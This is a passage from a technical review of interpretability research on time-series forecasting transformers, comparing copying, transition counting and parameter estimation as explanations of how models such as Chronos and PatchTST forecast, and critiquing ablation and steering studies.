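where $x$ is the true value and $\hat{x}$ the forecast. The researchers had rescaled every series to a mean of zero. A forecast of exactly zero then scores 200, the worst possible result, whatever the true value is, and a random guess does better whenever it has the right sign. But copying also came first when Zhang and Gilpin used MAE and mean squared error, so the ranking doesn't depend on this quirk.

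At a horizon of 50 steps, copying had the lowest MAE on electrocardiograms and electronic circuits and tied with Moirai on a set of coupled oscillators, but Moirai and Time-MoE did slightly better on simulated turbulence. Chronos also outperformed copying on the chaotic systems when the context was short. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that Chronos can continue a local trend in such cases, which a copier can't do.

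They say that a model that can't beat copying has arguably failed to learn the physics of the system. That is a reasonable standard for claims about physics, but a model that loses to a copier isn't necessarily copying. It could be using a different method badly. The evidence that Chronos copies is that its forecasts often look like an earlier part of the context. Its results on short contexts suggest that it must also do something else.

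### Why a longer context helps a copier

Over time, a chaotic system settles into a limited set of states called its attractor. The attractor has a dimension $d$, which doesn't have to be a whole number. If the context contains $L$ points spread over the attractor, the number of them within a small distance $r$ of the current state is roughly $kLr^d$, where $k$ is a constant. When $d=2$, for example, doubling the radius of a disc quadruples its area and so the number of points inside it. The nearest point is typically at the distance where this number reaches 1:

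$$kLr^d\approx1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\approx(kL)^{-1/d}.$$

The distance to the nearest match is thus proportional to $L^{-1/d}$. Making the context 16 times as long cuts this distance to a quarter when $d=2$, but only to a half when $d=4$.

Zhang and Gilpin reach the same result and give the example of a two-dimensional attractor, where the distance falls as $1/\sqrt{L}$. They found that the copier's error one step ahead was on average proportional to the distance, so the error follows the same power law. They then estimated the exponent separately for each chaotic system, and these estimates had a rank correlation of around 0.85 with the predicted values, $1/d$.

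This could help explain the in-context scaling law that Liu and colleagues found in Llama 2, whose error on simulated systems fell as a power of the context length. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that induction heads formed by training on text may act as a kind of copier in a language model. But they tested the link between exponent and dimension on their own algorithm, and many ways of learning from data produce power laws.

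A stricter test would compare Llama's exponents with those that copying predicts. Liu and colleagues measured squared error for systems without randomness, so the error of a model that copies should fall as $L^{-2/d}$, where $d$ is the system's dimension. If Llama's exponents followed this formula across systems of known dimension, the case that it copies would be much stronger.

Copying can't explain the results on Markov chains, and Zhang and Gilpin leave strongly random systems to future work. In a chain with four states, the current state will usually have occurred many times within the first 100 steps, so the nearest match is already exact and a longer context can't improve it. A model that copies would only repeat what happened after one of these occurrences. But Llama's probabilities kept getting closer to the true ones as the context grew, which requires combining many earlier occurrences.

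### Counting what came next

A forecaster can combine earlier occurrences of a pattern by counting what came next. In A A B A A B A A, the first five As are followed by A three times and B twice, so a forecaster that looks only at the current letter gives A a probability of 3/5 and B a probability of 2/5. A forecaster that looks at the last two letters finds two earlier occurrences of "A A", both followed by B, so it gives B a probability of 1.

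The forecast became certain because two letters describe the state of this system better than one. Likewise, a pendulum at its lowest point may be swinging left or right, so its position alone doesn't determine where it will be next. Two successive positions show the direction. Describing a state by several successive values of one measured quantity is called delay embedding. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that for a deterministic system with an attractor of dimension $d$, $2d+1$ successive values are generally enough to identify its state, even if nobody measures the system's other variables.

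Once a forecaster has counts for every state, it can forecast further ahead by updating a whole probability distribution. The rule that turns a distribution over present states into one over next states is called the transfer operator. For a system with finitely many states, it is a table of transition probabilities. With single letters as states, the example gives

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}3/5&2/5\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

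where the first row lists the probabilities of A and B after an A and the second row those after a B. Starting from a certain A, the probability of A is 0.6 after one step and $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times1=0.76$ after two. In the long run it approaches 5/7, about 0.71, and each step multiplies the remaining difference by −0.4. This factor is an eigenvalue of the table. The other eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to the long-run distribution, which no longer changes. The eigenvalues therefore show how quickly a system forgets its starting state.

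Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* that a transformer can do this kind of counting, and proved that two attention layers with one head each are enough. As in ordinary induction, the first layer tells each position which token came just before it. The second layer then attends equally to every position whose preceding token matches the current one. In A A B A A B A A, those are positions 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, which hold A, B, A, B and A. An equal mixture of these five tokens is 3/5 A and 2/5 B, the proportions in which A and B have followed A so far.

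They also trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, mostly with two or three states. Each sequence came from a new chain, so the models couldn't memorise the transition probabilities. At first, the models gave every state the same probability. They then learned to use how often each state occurred in the context, and later switched abruptly to using transitions. By the end of training, their attention patterns matched the construction in the proof. Their accuracy approached that of the best possible predictor, which gives state $j$ after state $i$ the probability

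$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ came after $i$, $N_i$ is the number of transitions out of $i$, and $k$ is the number of states. The added 1 reflects the fact that all transition probabilities were equally likely before the model saw any data. In the example with single letters, the formula gives A a probability of 4/7 instead of 3/5.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* calls these heads statistical induction heads, and they differ very little from heads that copy. If a head puts all its attention on one match, it copies what followed. If it spreads its attention equally over all matches, it counts. Zhang and Gilpin describe a similar continuum for numerical series. A forecaster can average the values that came after every earlier motif $m_j$, giving more weight to motifs closer to the latest motif $q$:

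$$\hat{x}=\sum_j w_j\,x_{j+1},\qquad w_j\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q-m_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $x_{j+1}$ is the value that came right after $m_j$. When $\sigma$ is very small, only the closest motif matters and the forecaster parrots. When $\sigma$ is very large, all motifs count equally and the forecast is the average of the whole context, which would look like the drift to the mean in some foundation models. Attention weights are also exponentials of similarity scores, so a transformer could implement this forecaster for any $\sigma$.

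Llama's error on random walks levels off early. This is consistent with both copying and counting, because a walk that has drifted to new values has few earlier visits to those values to match or count.

### Testing a transformer on a system it has never seen

In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) argue that small transformers do more than copy the past. They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on a single variable from one simulated system. The model sorted the values into 100 bins and learned to predict the next bin from up to 512 earlier ones. Without further training, it did better on a different system than simple baselines such as forecasting the mean.

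They repeated this with 500 pairs of training and test systems. To measure how much the two systems in each pair differed, they estimated simple transition probabilities for each system and compared them using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The transformer's error on the test system tended to be higher when the systems differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

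This correlation is not evidence that the model learns the new system's rule from the context. The formula that Bao and colleagues use to explain it is

$$\text{error}\approx H(p_{\text{new}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}),$$

where $H$ measures the unavoidable uncertainty in the new system. The right-hand side is exactly the error of a forecaster that keeps using the old system's transition probabilities on the new one. A model that adapted perfectly would only have the first term. The correlation therefore suggests that what the transformer learned in training still limits it, even if it adapts to some extent.

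Another experiment gives better evidence of adaptation. Bao and colleagues trained transformers on systems with three variables and tested them on Lorenz-96, a simple weather model that can have any number of variables. They varied this number from 3 to 25 but always showed the transformers only one variable. For each version, they looked for the Markov chain that best reproduced the transformers' predictions and recorded how many past values it used. The number of past values grew in proportion to the dimension of the attractor, as Takens' theorem would suggest. The transformers apparently used more of the past for more complex systems, without being told how complex each one was.

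Bao and colleagues also combined the attention weights of both layers into one matrix that estimates how much each earlier position contributes. The matrix's effective number of independent directions grew with the dimension of the attractor too. This makes it more plausible that attention produces the delay embedding, but they didn't alter the attention to see whether the forecasts changed.

One study estimated the transformer's transfer operator from short sequences of values that occurred repeatedly in the test data. For each sequence, the study collected many contexts that ended in it and recorded which values the transformer predicted next. This produced a table of transition probabilities between delay-embedded states. The study built a second table from the true system, with all its variables, by dividing its states into regions and counting the moves between them. The largest eigenvalues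 of the two tables were very similar. The transformer's table also reproduced the long-run distribution and the regions where the system tends to linger.

These properties are hard to reproduce, because the transformer saw only one variable of a system it had never been trained on. But a copier could produce a similar table, so the result doesn't show that the transformer computes a transfer operator. Suppose a copier picks one earlier A at random and repeats the letter that came after it. In the example above, it would write A three fifths of the time and B two fifths. The copier never counts anything, but a researcher who tabulates many of its forecasts recovers the right probabilities. Zhang and Gilpin prove that, for systems that keep revisiting their whole attractor, copying preserves such long-run properties when the context is long enough.

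The remaining evidence is about how the error depends on the context length $C$. If a state has $M$ possible successors and the context contains $N$ transitions out of that state, the expected KL divergence between the counted and the true probabilities is about

$$\frac{M-1}{2N}.$$

With two possible successors, 50 observations give an error of 0.01 and 100 give 0.005. Because the number of observations $N$ grows in proportion to the context length $C$, a counter's error should fall as $1/C$. Bao and colleagues found this scaling across their transformers, but they measured the error in the long-run distribution, not in the individual transition probabilities. A forecaster that counts how often each value occurs, ignoring what came before it, would also estimate the long-run distribution with an error that falls as $1/C$.

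Liu and colleagues measured Llama's error on Markov chains with the Bhattacharyya distance, which for small errors also depends on the squared difference between the true and estimated probabilities. The error of a program that counts transitions should therefore again fall roughly as $1/C$. Llama's error fell similarly to that of such a program.

### What very small transformers can compute

Counting works for any system that returns to the same states. Many physical systems follow simple equations, so a model could instead estimate the few numbers in the equation and calculate the next value from them. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, examined when a single attention layer can do this.

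One of their systems is a weight on a spring, observed only through its position. Its next position is a weighted sum of the last two:

$$x_{t+1}=a_1x_t+a_2x_{t-1}.$$

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so if the forecast is just one attention head's output multiplied by a constant, $a_1$ and $a_2$ must have the same sign. With a stiff spring, they were −0.44 and −0.98, and the head reproduced the motion well. With a softer spring, $a_1$ was positive and $a_2$ negative, and the head got the frequency wrong. Using two heads solved the problem, because the model could add one head's output and subtract the other's.

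Extrapolating a straight line also requires a negative weight, since the next value is $2x_t-x_{t-1}$. Copying and counting need only positive weights, so they suit a single attention head better. Ordinary transformers have many heads as well as MLPs and residual connections, so this limit doesn't apply to them, though it may still make some methods easier to learn than others.

Duthé and colleagues also tested how much history a model needs. They used two weights connected by springs, a system with a four-dimensional state (two positions and two velocities). When the model was given both positions, three time steps were enough to recover the system's two frequencies. When it was given only one position, three steps were not enough but four were, so a longer history made up for the missing measurement.

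The Van der Pol oscillator settles into a repeating cycle in which the same position occurs at two different points. A transformer given only the last five positions forecast the next one much better than an MLP given only the current position. For each position, the output of the attention layer took one of two values, depending on the point in the cycle. This is direct evidence that the layer adds the information missing from the current position. The comparison with the MLP is weaker evidence for attention, because the MLP was given no past positions. A polynomial formula that used past positions did about as well as the transformers that had no information about the order of their inputs.

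A model can have a long enough history and still be unable to use it. For a system with a two-dimensional attractor, Takens' theorem implies that five past values should be enough. But models with only two internal dimensions gave inconsistent results and squeezed the states into a narrow band, while models with three kept the states apart. The network apparently needs extra internal dimensions to separate the states before an MLP can map them to a forecast.

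An earlier study went further and changed what a model represents internally. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on frictionless oscillators. Each model received a series of positions $x$ and velocities $v$ and had to predict the next pair. The frequency $\omega$ and the time step $\Delta t$ varied from series to series, so the model had to infer their effect from the context. The exact rule is

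$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{n+1}\\v_{n+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega\Delta t&\frac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t\\-\omega\sin\omega\Delta t&\cos\omega\Delta t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_n\\v_n\end{pmatrix}.$$

The method that uses this matrix is called the matrix exponential method. The researchers compared it with two approximate methods, one that combines several earlier steps and one that uses higher derivatives at the latest step. Each method has its own intermediate quantities, such as the four entries of the matrix above. If a model uses a method, that method's quantities should be readable from the model's activations, and models that represent them better should make better predictions. These quantities should also account for most of the variation in some activations, and changing them should change the forecast accordingly.

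The matrix exponential did best on all four criteria. Its entries explained up to 78 per cent of the variation in a model's activations, compared with 53 and 42 per cent for the other methods. When the researchers replaced activations with values calculated only from the matrix, 18 of the 25 models still forecast better than guessing the average. They also calculated the replacements for a different time step or frequency, and the forecasts changed largely as if the input had come from an oscillator with the new value.

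This is much stronger evidence than a match between outputs, but it shows what information the models use more clearly than how they use it. The matrix depends only on $\omega$ and $\Delta t$, so a model that uses another method based on these two numbers might also store something from which the matrix can be calculated. Likewise, a model that uses the matrix might show signs of the other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues think this explains the signs of the other two methods, but they don't rule out that the models combine several methods. Guessing the average is also an easy baseline to beat. On oscillators with friction, the matrix explained at most 16 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the researchers list no successful intervention.

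Still, at least some small transformers seem to estimate a rule's parameters, which neither copying nor counting requires. These models were trained on thousands of frictionless oscillators, which all follow one formula with different parameters. A model trained on many kinds of data may be less likely to learn any particular formula.

### Which experiment separates copying from counting?

Zhang and Gilpin draw a parallel between parroting and induction heads, and suggest that several heads together could match a whole motif. This remains an analogy unless someone removes the heads and finds that the model stops copying.

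Researchers have done such ablations in language models, but on lists of words and other tokens rather than forecasts. Bajaj and colleagues found that removing induction heads made models less likely to recall the next word in a list. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), removing them lowered the probability of the next item more than removing random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons, but the largest difference was only about 0.02 percentage points. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the single strongest induction head clearly impaired copying in three small models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer impaired copying at least as much, so simple copying in these models doesn't depend on attention heads alone.

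*Dissecting Chronos* (2026) reports 392 ablations of features found in Chronos with sparse autoencoders, and every ablation made the forecasts worse. This shows that the features affect the forecasts, but it doesn't test whether Chronos copies earlier values. A brief search found no study that removes suspected copying heads from Chronos and checks whether it still repeats earlier stretches.

A simple experiment on the input could distinguish a counter from a copier that relies on one match. A researcher starts with a series whose latest motif has occurred ten times before, followed by a 5 every time. They change one of these ten 5s to a 9, run the model once and read off its probabilities for the next value. A counter should move about a tenth of its probability from 5 to 9, whichever 5 was changed. A copier should switch almost completely to 9 if the change affects the match it relies on,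 and ignore the change otherwise. The researcher needs to look at a single context, because averaging over many would make the copier look like a counter.

A model that estimates the parameters of an equation might instead predict a value that occurs nowhere in the context, such as 5.3, because the altered point would slightly change its estimates. Testing this would require a series generated by a real equation, ending in a state the system has never visited before.

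Activation patching could then show which heads are responsible. The researcher would insert one head's output on the altered series into a run on the original series. The head carries the counts if this alone moves a tenth of the probability to 9, and a copy if it moves nearly all of the probability. As a control, removing the same heads should do much less harm to forecasts of series with no repeated stretches. Otherwise, the heads may be important for every forecast.

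## What has been found inside models trained on time series?

Researchers have only recently begun to look inside trained forecasting models, mostly with tools borrowed from work on language models. Chronos suits these tools because it has the structure of a language model. *Explore the Use of Time Series Foundation Model for Car-Following Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes how Chronos rescales a series, sorts the values into a fixed vocabulary and trains a T5 network, a design Google developed for text, on the resulting tokens. The vocabulary has 4,096 bins. If 250 becomes 1.25 after rescaling and the bins are 0.01 wide, the model receives only the number of the bin that covers 1.25 to 1.26. An encoder processes the context, and a decoder then produces the forecast one bin at a time while attending to the encoder's output.

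Because Chronos gives a probability for every bin, the logit lens works on it as it does on text. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2026) applied it after each decoder layer. In the early layers, the most likely forecasts often didn't connect with the end of the context. In the middle layers, several continuations were still likely, and by the last layer only one was. Sparse autoencoders need only activations, so they would also work on models without bins, but finding out what their features represent is harder.

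### Labelling features without words

To interpret a feature in a language model, a researcher can read the passages that activate it and look for what they have in common. A stretch of electricity data can't be read this way, so in *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra generated series with known properties, such as a trend, a season, a sudden shift in level or changing noise. Mishra labeled a feature if its activation correlated well enough with one of these properties, and otherwise counted it as unknown.

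Mishra trained sparse autoencoders at six points in Chronos-T5-Large, which has 710 million parameters and 24 layers in each of the encoder and decoder. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features and kept only the 64 strongest at a time. Across all six autoencoders, 82.8 per cent of the features remained unlabelled. The table shows the results for the three encoder layers.

| Encoder layer | Labelled (%) | Active (%) | Upward shifts | Downward shifts | Seasonality |
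|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 4.9 | 4.8 | 66 | 46 | 12 |
| 12th | 25.8 | 23.3 | 1,024 | under 10 | 45 |
| 24th | 59.8 | 54.0 | 1,097 | 210 | 1,439 |

Mishra concludes that the middle of the encoder detects abrupt changes and that its last layer holds the richest description of the series. But the share of labelled features closely follows the share that are active, so the last layer may look richer mainly because it uses more of its features. The conclusion about the middle layer is also doubtful, because a detector of abrupt changes should respond to drops as well as jumps. This layer has 1,024 features for upward shifts and fewer than ten for downward ones, and 220 for rising trends but only 16 for falling ones. A feature that responds to high values could correlate with both upward shifts and rising trends.

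At most, these correlations show that Chronos holds some information about the shape of a series.

### Does every feature matter?

Mishra tested whether the features matter by ablating them one at a time in the three encoder layers and measuring the change in CRPS. All 392 ablations made the forecasts worse, which Mishra takes as proof that the model uses every feature tested. The table shows how much CRPS rose.

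| Encoder layer | Features tested | Mean rise | Median | Largest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 |
| 12th | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 |
| 24th | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 |
| 24th, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 |

The method has a confound. Each ablation ran the original activation $h$ through the autoencoder, set one feature to zero and put the rebuilt activation back into the model. An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so this would change the forecast even if no feature were removed. Let $\hat h$ be the full reconstruction and $\hat h_{-j}$ the reconstruction without feature $j$. The rise over the unmodified model is then

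$$\bigl[\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat h)-\mathrm{CRPS}(h)\bigr]+\bigl[\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat h_{-j})-\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat h)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the change in CRPS caused by reconstruction, which is the same for every feature in a layer. Only the second depends on feature $j$. The paper subtracts the "original" CRPS but does not specify whether that run also passed through the autoencoder, and it reports no run with a full reconstruction. If the baseline was the unmodified model, reconstruction error alone could have made all 392 results positive.

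The larger run suggests that this happened in the last encoder layer. Reconstruction alone may have added about 2.4 to CRPS in every test, which would explain why 200 different features seemed to matter almost equally. It is hard to believe that they really do. When Mishra removed the features cumulatively, CRPS was 3.59 at the start and 3.58 with all 200 gone, which is inconsistent with each feature contributing 2.37. The results fit if the unmodified model scores about 1.2, reconstruction raises this to about 3.6, and the 200 features contribute almost nothing.

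Reconstruction error can't explain the largest rises in the 12th layer, though. Half of the rises there were below 1.26, so the error probably adds no more than that to each, yet one rise was 38.61. Some of that may be noise, since the smaller runs used only 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each. In the last layer, the largest rise was 11.65 in the small run but only 2.44 in the larger one. Still, removing 64 features together from the 12th layer raised CRPS from 2.61 to 25.32, so the model seems to depend on at least some of them.

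Mishra doesn't give the label of the feature whose ablation did the most damage, so that result doesn't support the claim that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than on periodic patterns. All the ablations used a single benchmark, the electricity-transformer data, and the results may not hold for other series.

In the last encoder layer, removing 64 features together improved CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that these features help with other kinds of data but worsen forecasts on this benchmark. The larger run showed almost no improvement after 200 removals, though. If both CRPS figures include the error added by reconstruction, the forecasts made without these features may still be worse than the intact model's.

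The researcher can avoid the confound by replacing $h$ with $h-z_jd_j$, where $d_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ adds to the reconstruction and $z_j$ is its strength. This removes the feature's contribution and keeps everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

The same precaution matters for other foundation models. *TimeSAE* reports features in MOMENT that can be adjusted to change the model's output, but the autoencoder used to find them accounts for only 79 per cent of the variance in the activations. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* also finds features that match temporal patterns, and describes this as an initial step.

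### Why do simple linear models keep up?

DLinear, a model that forecasts with a single linear layer, matches or outperforms many transformers on the standard benchmarks. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looks for the reason inside PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in patches of 16 values. Language models seem to store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, a method called superposition. If forecasting benchmarks don't require superposition, a transformer has less of an advantage over a linear model.

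Yıldırım used a one-layer PatchTST, which did about as well as the published three-layer version on weather and electricity data but clearly worse on traffic. He then trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP's activations and ran the model with their full reconstructions in place of the activations, the control missing from the Chronos study. Across eight datasets and four horizons, the replacement changed the mean squared error by between −1.0 and +3.3 per cent.

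If the MLP packed many features into few dimensions, a larger autoencoder should recover features that a smaller one misses, and its reconstructions should give better forecasts. But making the autoencoder eight times as large changed the error by only 0.2 per cent on average. Yıldırım also made the ten most active features five times as strong, which changed the forecasts by about 0.03 on data rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

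The results would be similar if the forecasts depended little on the MLP, whether or not it used superposition. On traffic data at a horizon of 336 steps, the smallest autoencoder averaged 0.3 active features per patch, so it had none for most patches, yet the error rose by only 3 per cent. The abstract also cites inactive features in the large autoencoders as evidence against superposition, but outside the traffic data no more than 7 per cent were inactive. The success of such a small network is probably stronger evidence that the benchmarks are undemanding than the autoencoder results are.

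Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, point out that a lack of superposition doesn't mean a lack of nonlinear features. A patch's variance is an example. The patches (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same variance, so a weighted sum that gives the correct variance for both must give the same value for their average, (0, 0), but the variance of (0, 0) is zero. A linear layer therefore can't compute variance, though it can easily compute whether a patch rises from its first value to its last.

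One study trained linear probes on PatchTST's activations before and after each component. When the patches entered the model, the probes identified whether a patch was rising with at least 94.9 per cent accuracy. For variance and two other nonlinear properties, accuracy was between 28 and 55 per cent, where chance is 25. In the first layer, attention raised accuracy on these three properties by 6 percentage points on average, and the MLP raised it by 20.

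This split between attention and the MLP depends on what each token contains. When each token held a single value, the MLP added only 2 points and attention added 11, presumably because a single value has no variance for the MLP to compute. Attention also contributed more than the MLP in iTransformer, which turns each variable's whole history into one token.

None of this shows that the forecasts depend on the variance. Kim and Kim tried to erase individual properties from the activations, but the procedure removed between 33 and 94 per cent of the dimensions, and the results were inconclusive. Their ablations of whole components are more informative. Removing attention from a trained PatchTST raised its error by 14.4 per cent, but a model trained without attention from the start was only 2.0 per cent worse than the full one. The task therefore hardly requires attention, even though the trained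 model relies on it, and an ablation can establish only that reliance.

### Adding a trend or a season

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, changed what foundation models produce by adding to their activations, a method known as steering. They generated many constant series and many sine waves and ran both through the model. At each layer $i$, they subtracted the median activations for the constant series from those for the waves. They then gave the model a constant series and added this difference, $S_i$, at every position:

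$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\lambda S_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Chronos then forecast a wave instead of a flat line. The same method produced a rising trend, and a mixture of the two differences produced a rising wave. The method also worked on MOMENT, which Wiliński and colleagues used to reconstruct a series rather than forecast it. It needed a strength of about 0.1 for Chronos and 1 for MOMENT, and changing a single position was not enough. The researchers also steered heartbeat recordings from a normal class to an abnormal one.

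This shows more than a probe can, because changing the activations changed the output. But a typical constant series has activations close to the median for constant series, so adding the difference in one layer with $\lambda=1$ gives it roughly the activations of a typical wave. A wave in the output is then unsurprising, however the model represents waves.

Steering along this direction is enough to produce a pattern, but the model may not need the direction to forecast a real seasonal series. To test that, the researchers could remove the seasonal direction while the model forecasts a series with both a trend and a season, then check whether the forecast loses the season but keeps the trend. A random change of the same size would be the control.

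### Patching a small classifier

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) used activation patching on a transformer that classifies time series instead of forecasting them. The model had three layers of eight attention heads each. It identified which of nine speakers had pronounced a Japanese vowel, using recordings of 25 time steps with 12 measurements per step, and was right on 97.6 per cent of the test recordings.

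One experiment used two recordings of the same speaker. The model classified the first correctly with near certainty but got the second wrong, giving the right speaker a probability of only 11 per cent. Copying the output of all first-layer attention heads from the first recording into the second raised this probability to nearly 100 per cent. Copying the output of head 6 alone raised it to 79 per cent, and four other heads in that layer had effects almost as large.

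In a second pair of recordings, from a different speaker, the first layer again had the largest effect, but this time the most influential head was head 3, which raised the probability by only 19 percentage points. The first layer may therefore matter most in general, while the role of a particular head seems to depend on the example. The first layer's large effect is not very surprising, since replacing its attention output brings in a lot of information about the other recording.

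The effects of the patches didn't simply add together either. When Kalnāre and colleagues combined the best patches of single heads at single time steps, five of them raised the probability to 54 per cent, but adding a sixth lowered it to 48. They drew the most influential patches as a graph that runs from time steps through heads to the predicted speaker. The graph shows where helpful information can enter the computation, but not what the heads calculate from it. It also doesn't show that any one head is necessary, since several can each largely correct the answer alone. Kalnāre and colleagues say they did not fully reverse-engineer the model.

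### From components to a circuit

Bao and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the study of transfer operators, tested suspected copying heads in Chronos by removing them. They distinguish sharp heads, which put most of their attention on a few positions, from diffuse heads, which spread it widely. In an example where Chronos repeated an earlier stretch of the context, removing a single sharp head could break the repetition, while removing the most diffuse 32 per cent of heads left it intact.

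They also propose a way to rank heads from the weights alone. The query and key weights of a head combine into one matrix that determines how it compares positions. If the singular values of this matrix, which measure how strongly it acts along different directions, are $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, its stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank is 1.02 for singular values of 10, 1 and 1, where one direction dominates, and 3 for three equal values. Sharp heads should tend to have a low stable rank, because a few strong directions can make one position stand out.

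Bao and colleagues removed heads in order of stable rank, starting with the highest, and found that this did little damage, especially in the middle layers. Across several foundation models, they could remove 28 per cent of all heads, as well as some MLPs, while performance fell by 6 per cent or less. This fits an earlier finding by Wiliński and colleagues, who removed blocks of layers with similar activations from MOMENT and, after fine-tuning, got almost the same forecasting errors.

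The sharp heads seem to be the closest thing to a circuit that anyone has found in a time-series foundation model. The ablation is evidence that Chronos needs them to copy, and copying is at least a definite procedure. But an explanation of the forecast would also have to show how earlier layers help these heads locate the right part of the series, as a previous-token head does for an induction head. Chronos has to match a run of several approximate values, and nobody appears to have traced how it does this.

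Sparse-autoencoder features could help, but no study seems to have connected them into a circuit, and Mishra leaves this to future work. A researcher could look for encoder features that determine where a sharp head attends, then use them to redirect the head to a different earlier stretch of the series. If Chronos then continued with the values that followed that stretch, the experiment would support a specific account of how the model forecasts, rather than only showing that a component matters.

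## Do learned numerical rules hold outside the tested range?

Chronos can forecast a repeating series by copying an earlier stretch, and GPT-J can add small numbers with neurons that respond to ranges and remainders. Both methods work on the data researchers tested, but new data can differ in four ways. The numbers can be larger or have more digits. The series or the forecast horizon can be longer. Familiar patterns can occur in a new combination, such as a season on top of a trend. The process that generates the data can also change. For example, if a shop doubles its opening hours, its past sales are no longer a good guide to its future sales.

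A method can work under one of these departures from the tested range and fail under another. Someone who knows the exact procedure can work out on paper where it will fail.

### Copying on a trend

Suppose Zhang and Gilpin's parroting algorithm is given the series 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and uses the last two values, 99 and 100, as its motif. The closest earlier pair that doesn't overlap with the motif is 97, 98. The algorithm copies what followed that pair and repeats it, so it forecasts 99, 100, 99, 100. The true continuation is 101, 102, 103, 104. The forecast's mean absolute error is 3, which is worse than the 2.5 of a naive baseline that repeats 100.

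A longer motif makes the forecast worse. With a motif of ten values, the closest earlier stretch is 81 to 90, and each of the first ten forecasts is 10 too low. This happens because a copier can only output values that already occur in the context. Averaging the continuations of several matches doesn't help, because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

Zhang and Gilpin mention a slightly different, older method, by Farmer and Sidorowich, that fits a local linear model to several close matches. Near the end of this series, 97 is followed by 98, 98 by 99 and 99 by 100, so the fitted rule is "add 1" and the forecast is 101. But if a new product's sales were about to level off, this method would extend them in a straight line, and copying would give a better forecast.

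Copying also has trouble with a seasonal cycle on top of a trend. For example, the sequence 10, 12, 11, 13, 15, 14, 16, 18 has a three-step cycle and continues with 17, 19, 21. Its last two values, 16 and 18, are at the same point in the cycle as 13 and 15. But the trend makes the pair 15, 14 slightly closer in value, so the copier matches the wrong part of the cycle and forecasts 16, 18, 16.

When the level of a series changes, a copier fails only temporarily. Suppose a season of 5, 8, 3 jumps by 10, and the context ends in 5, 8, 3, 15, 18. The closest earlier pair is 5, 8, so the copier forecasts 3 instead of 13. Once the new level has lasted for a full season and the context ends in 15, 18, 13, 15, 18, the copier finds an exact match and forecasts correctly again.

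### Larger and longer numbers

The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found active for results between 150 and 180 contributes nothing when the result is 400. A model that adds with such neurons needs others for results around 400, and those would reduce its training loss only if such results occurred in training.

A code with a period of 10 works better on larger numbers because it puts numbers that end in the same digit, such as 36 and 1,036, at the same point on a circle. A rule learned on small numbers therefore gives the right last digit for 1,036 + 2,059, if the model places both numbers correctly. But the circle can't distinguish 3,095 from 95. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe adds circles with periods of 2, 5 and 100, but all four circles repeat after 100 steps, so together they give only the last two digits.

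The rest has to come from the helix's linear part, which rises steadily with the number. Suppose a model can read this part with an error of 1 per cent. The error must be less than 50 for the model to pick the right hundred, so it can do this for numbers up to about 5,000. Beyond that, it should start to make errors that are multiples of 100. This prediction follows from the proposed representation and would be easy to check in a model that represents numbers this large in the same way.

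Adding longer numbers also takes more carries. Suppose a model that looks ahead only one digit, as *The Lookahead Limitation* reports, assumes that there is no carry whenever the next column adds up to 9. With random digits, about a tenth of columns add up to 9, and about half of those receive a carry from the right. Each extra digit therefore introduces an error into about 5 per cent of the sums that were still correct. The model would get 91 per cent of three-digit sums right, so a test on those would make its method look fairly reliable, but it would get only 40 per cent of 20-digit sums and 9 per cent of 50-digit sums right.

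A model that writes out the sum column by column, starting from the right, doesn't have to look ahead, so its accuracy depends on how reliable each step is. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong, 100 steps in a row succeed 90 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37 per cent. Trained models can do much better, and one correctly predicted 619 lines of a Collatz program in a row. But Llama 3.1 70B failed on long lists even when the prompt included the procedure, so a model that can state the steps won't necessarily carry them out correctly at every length.

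When a language model can run code, the length of the numbers hardly matters, because a short program can add whole numbers of any size exactly. Rezaee counts this as a different ability, since the model only writes the program and a computer does the adding. A model with tools may be entirely reliable on 50-digit sums, but its score is not evidence that its own addition circuits can handle them. In the fields that Rezaee reviewed, language models that seemed to match specialised ones had often left the computation to something else, trained on the test data or received more information.

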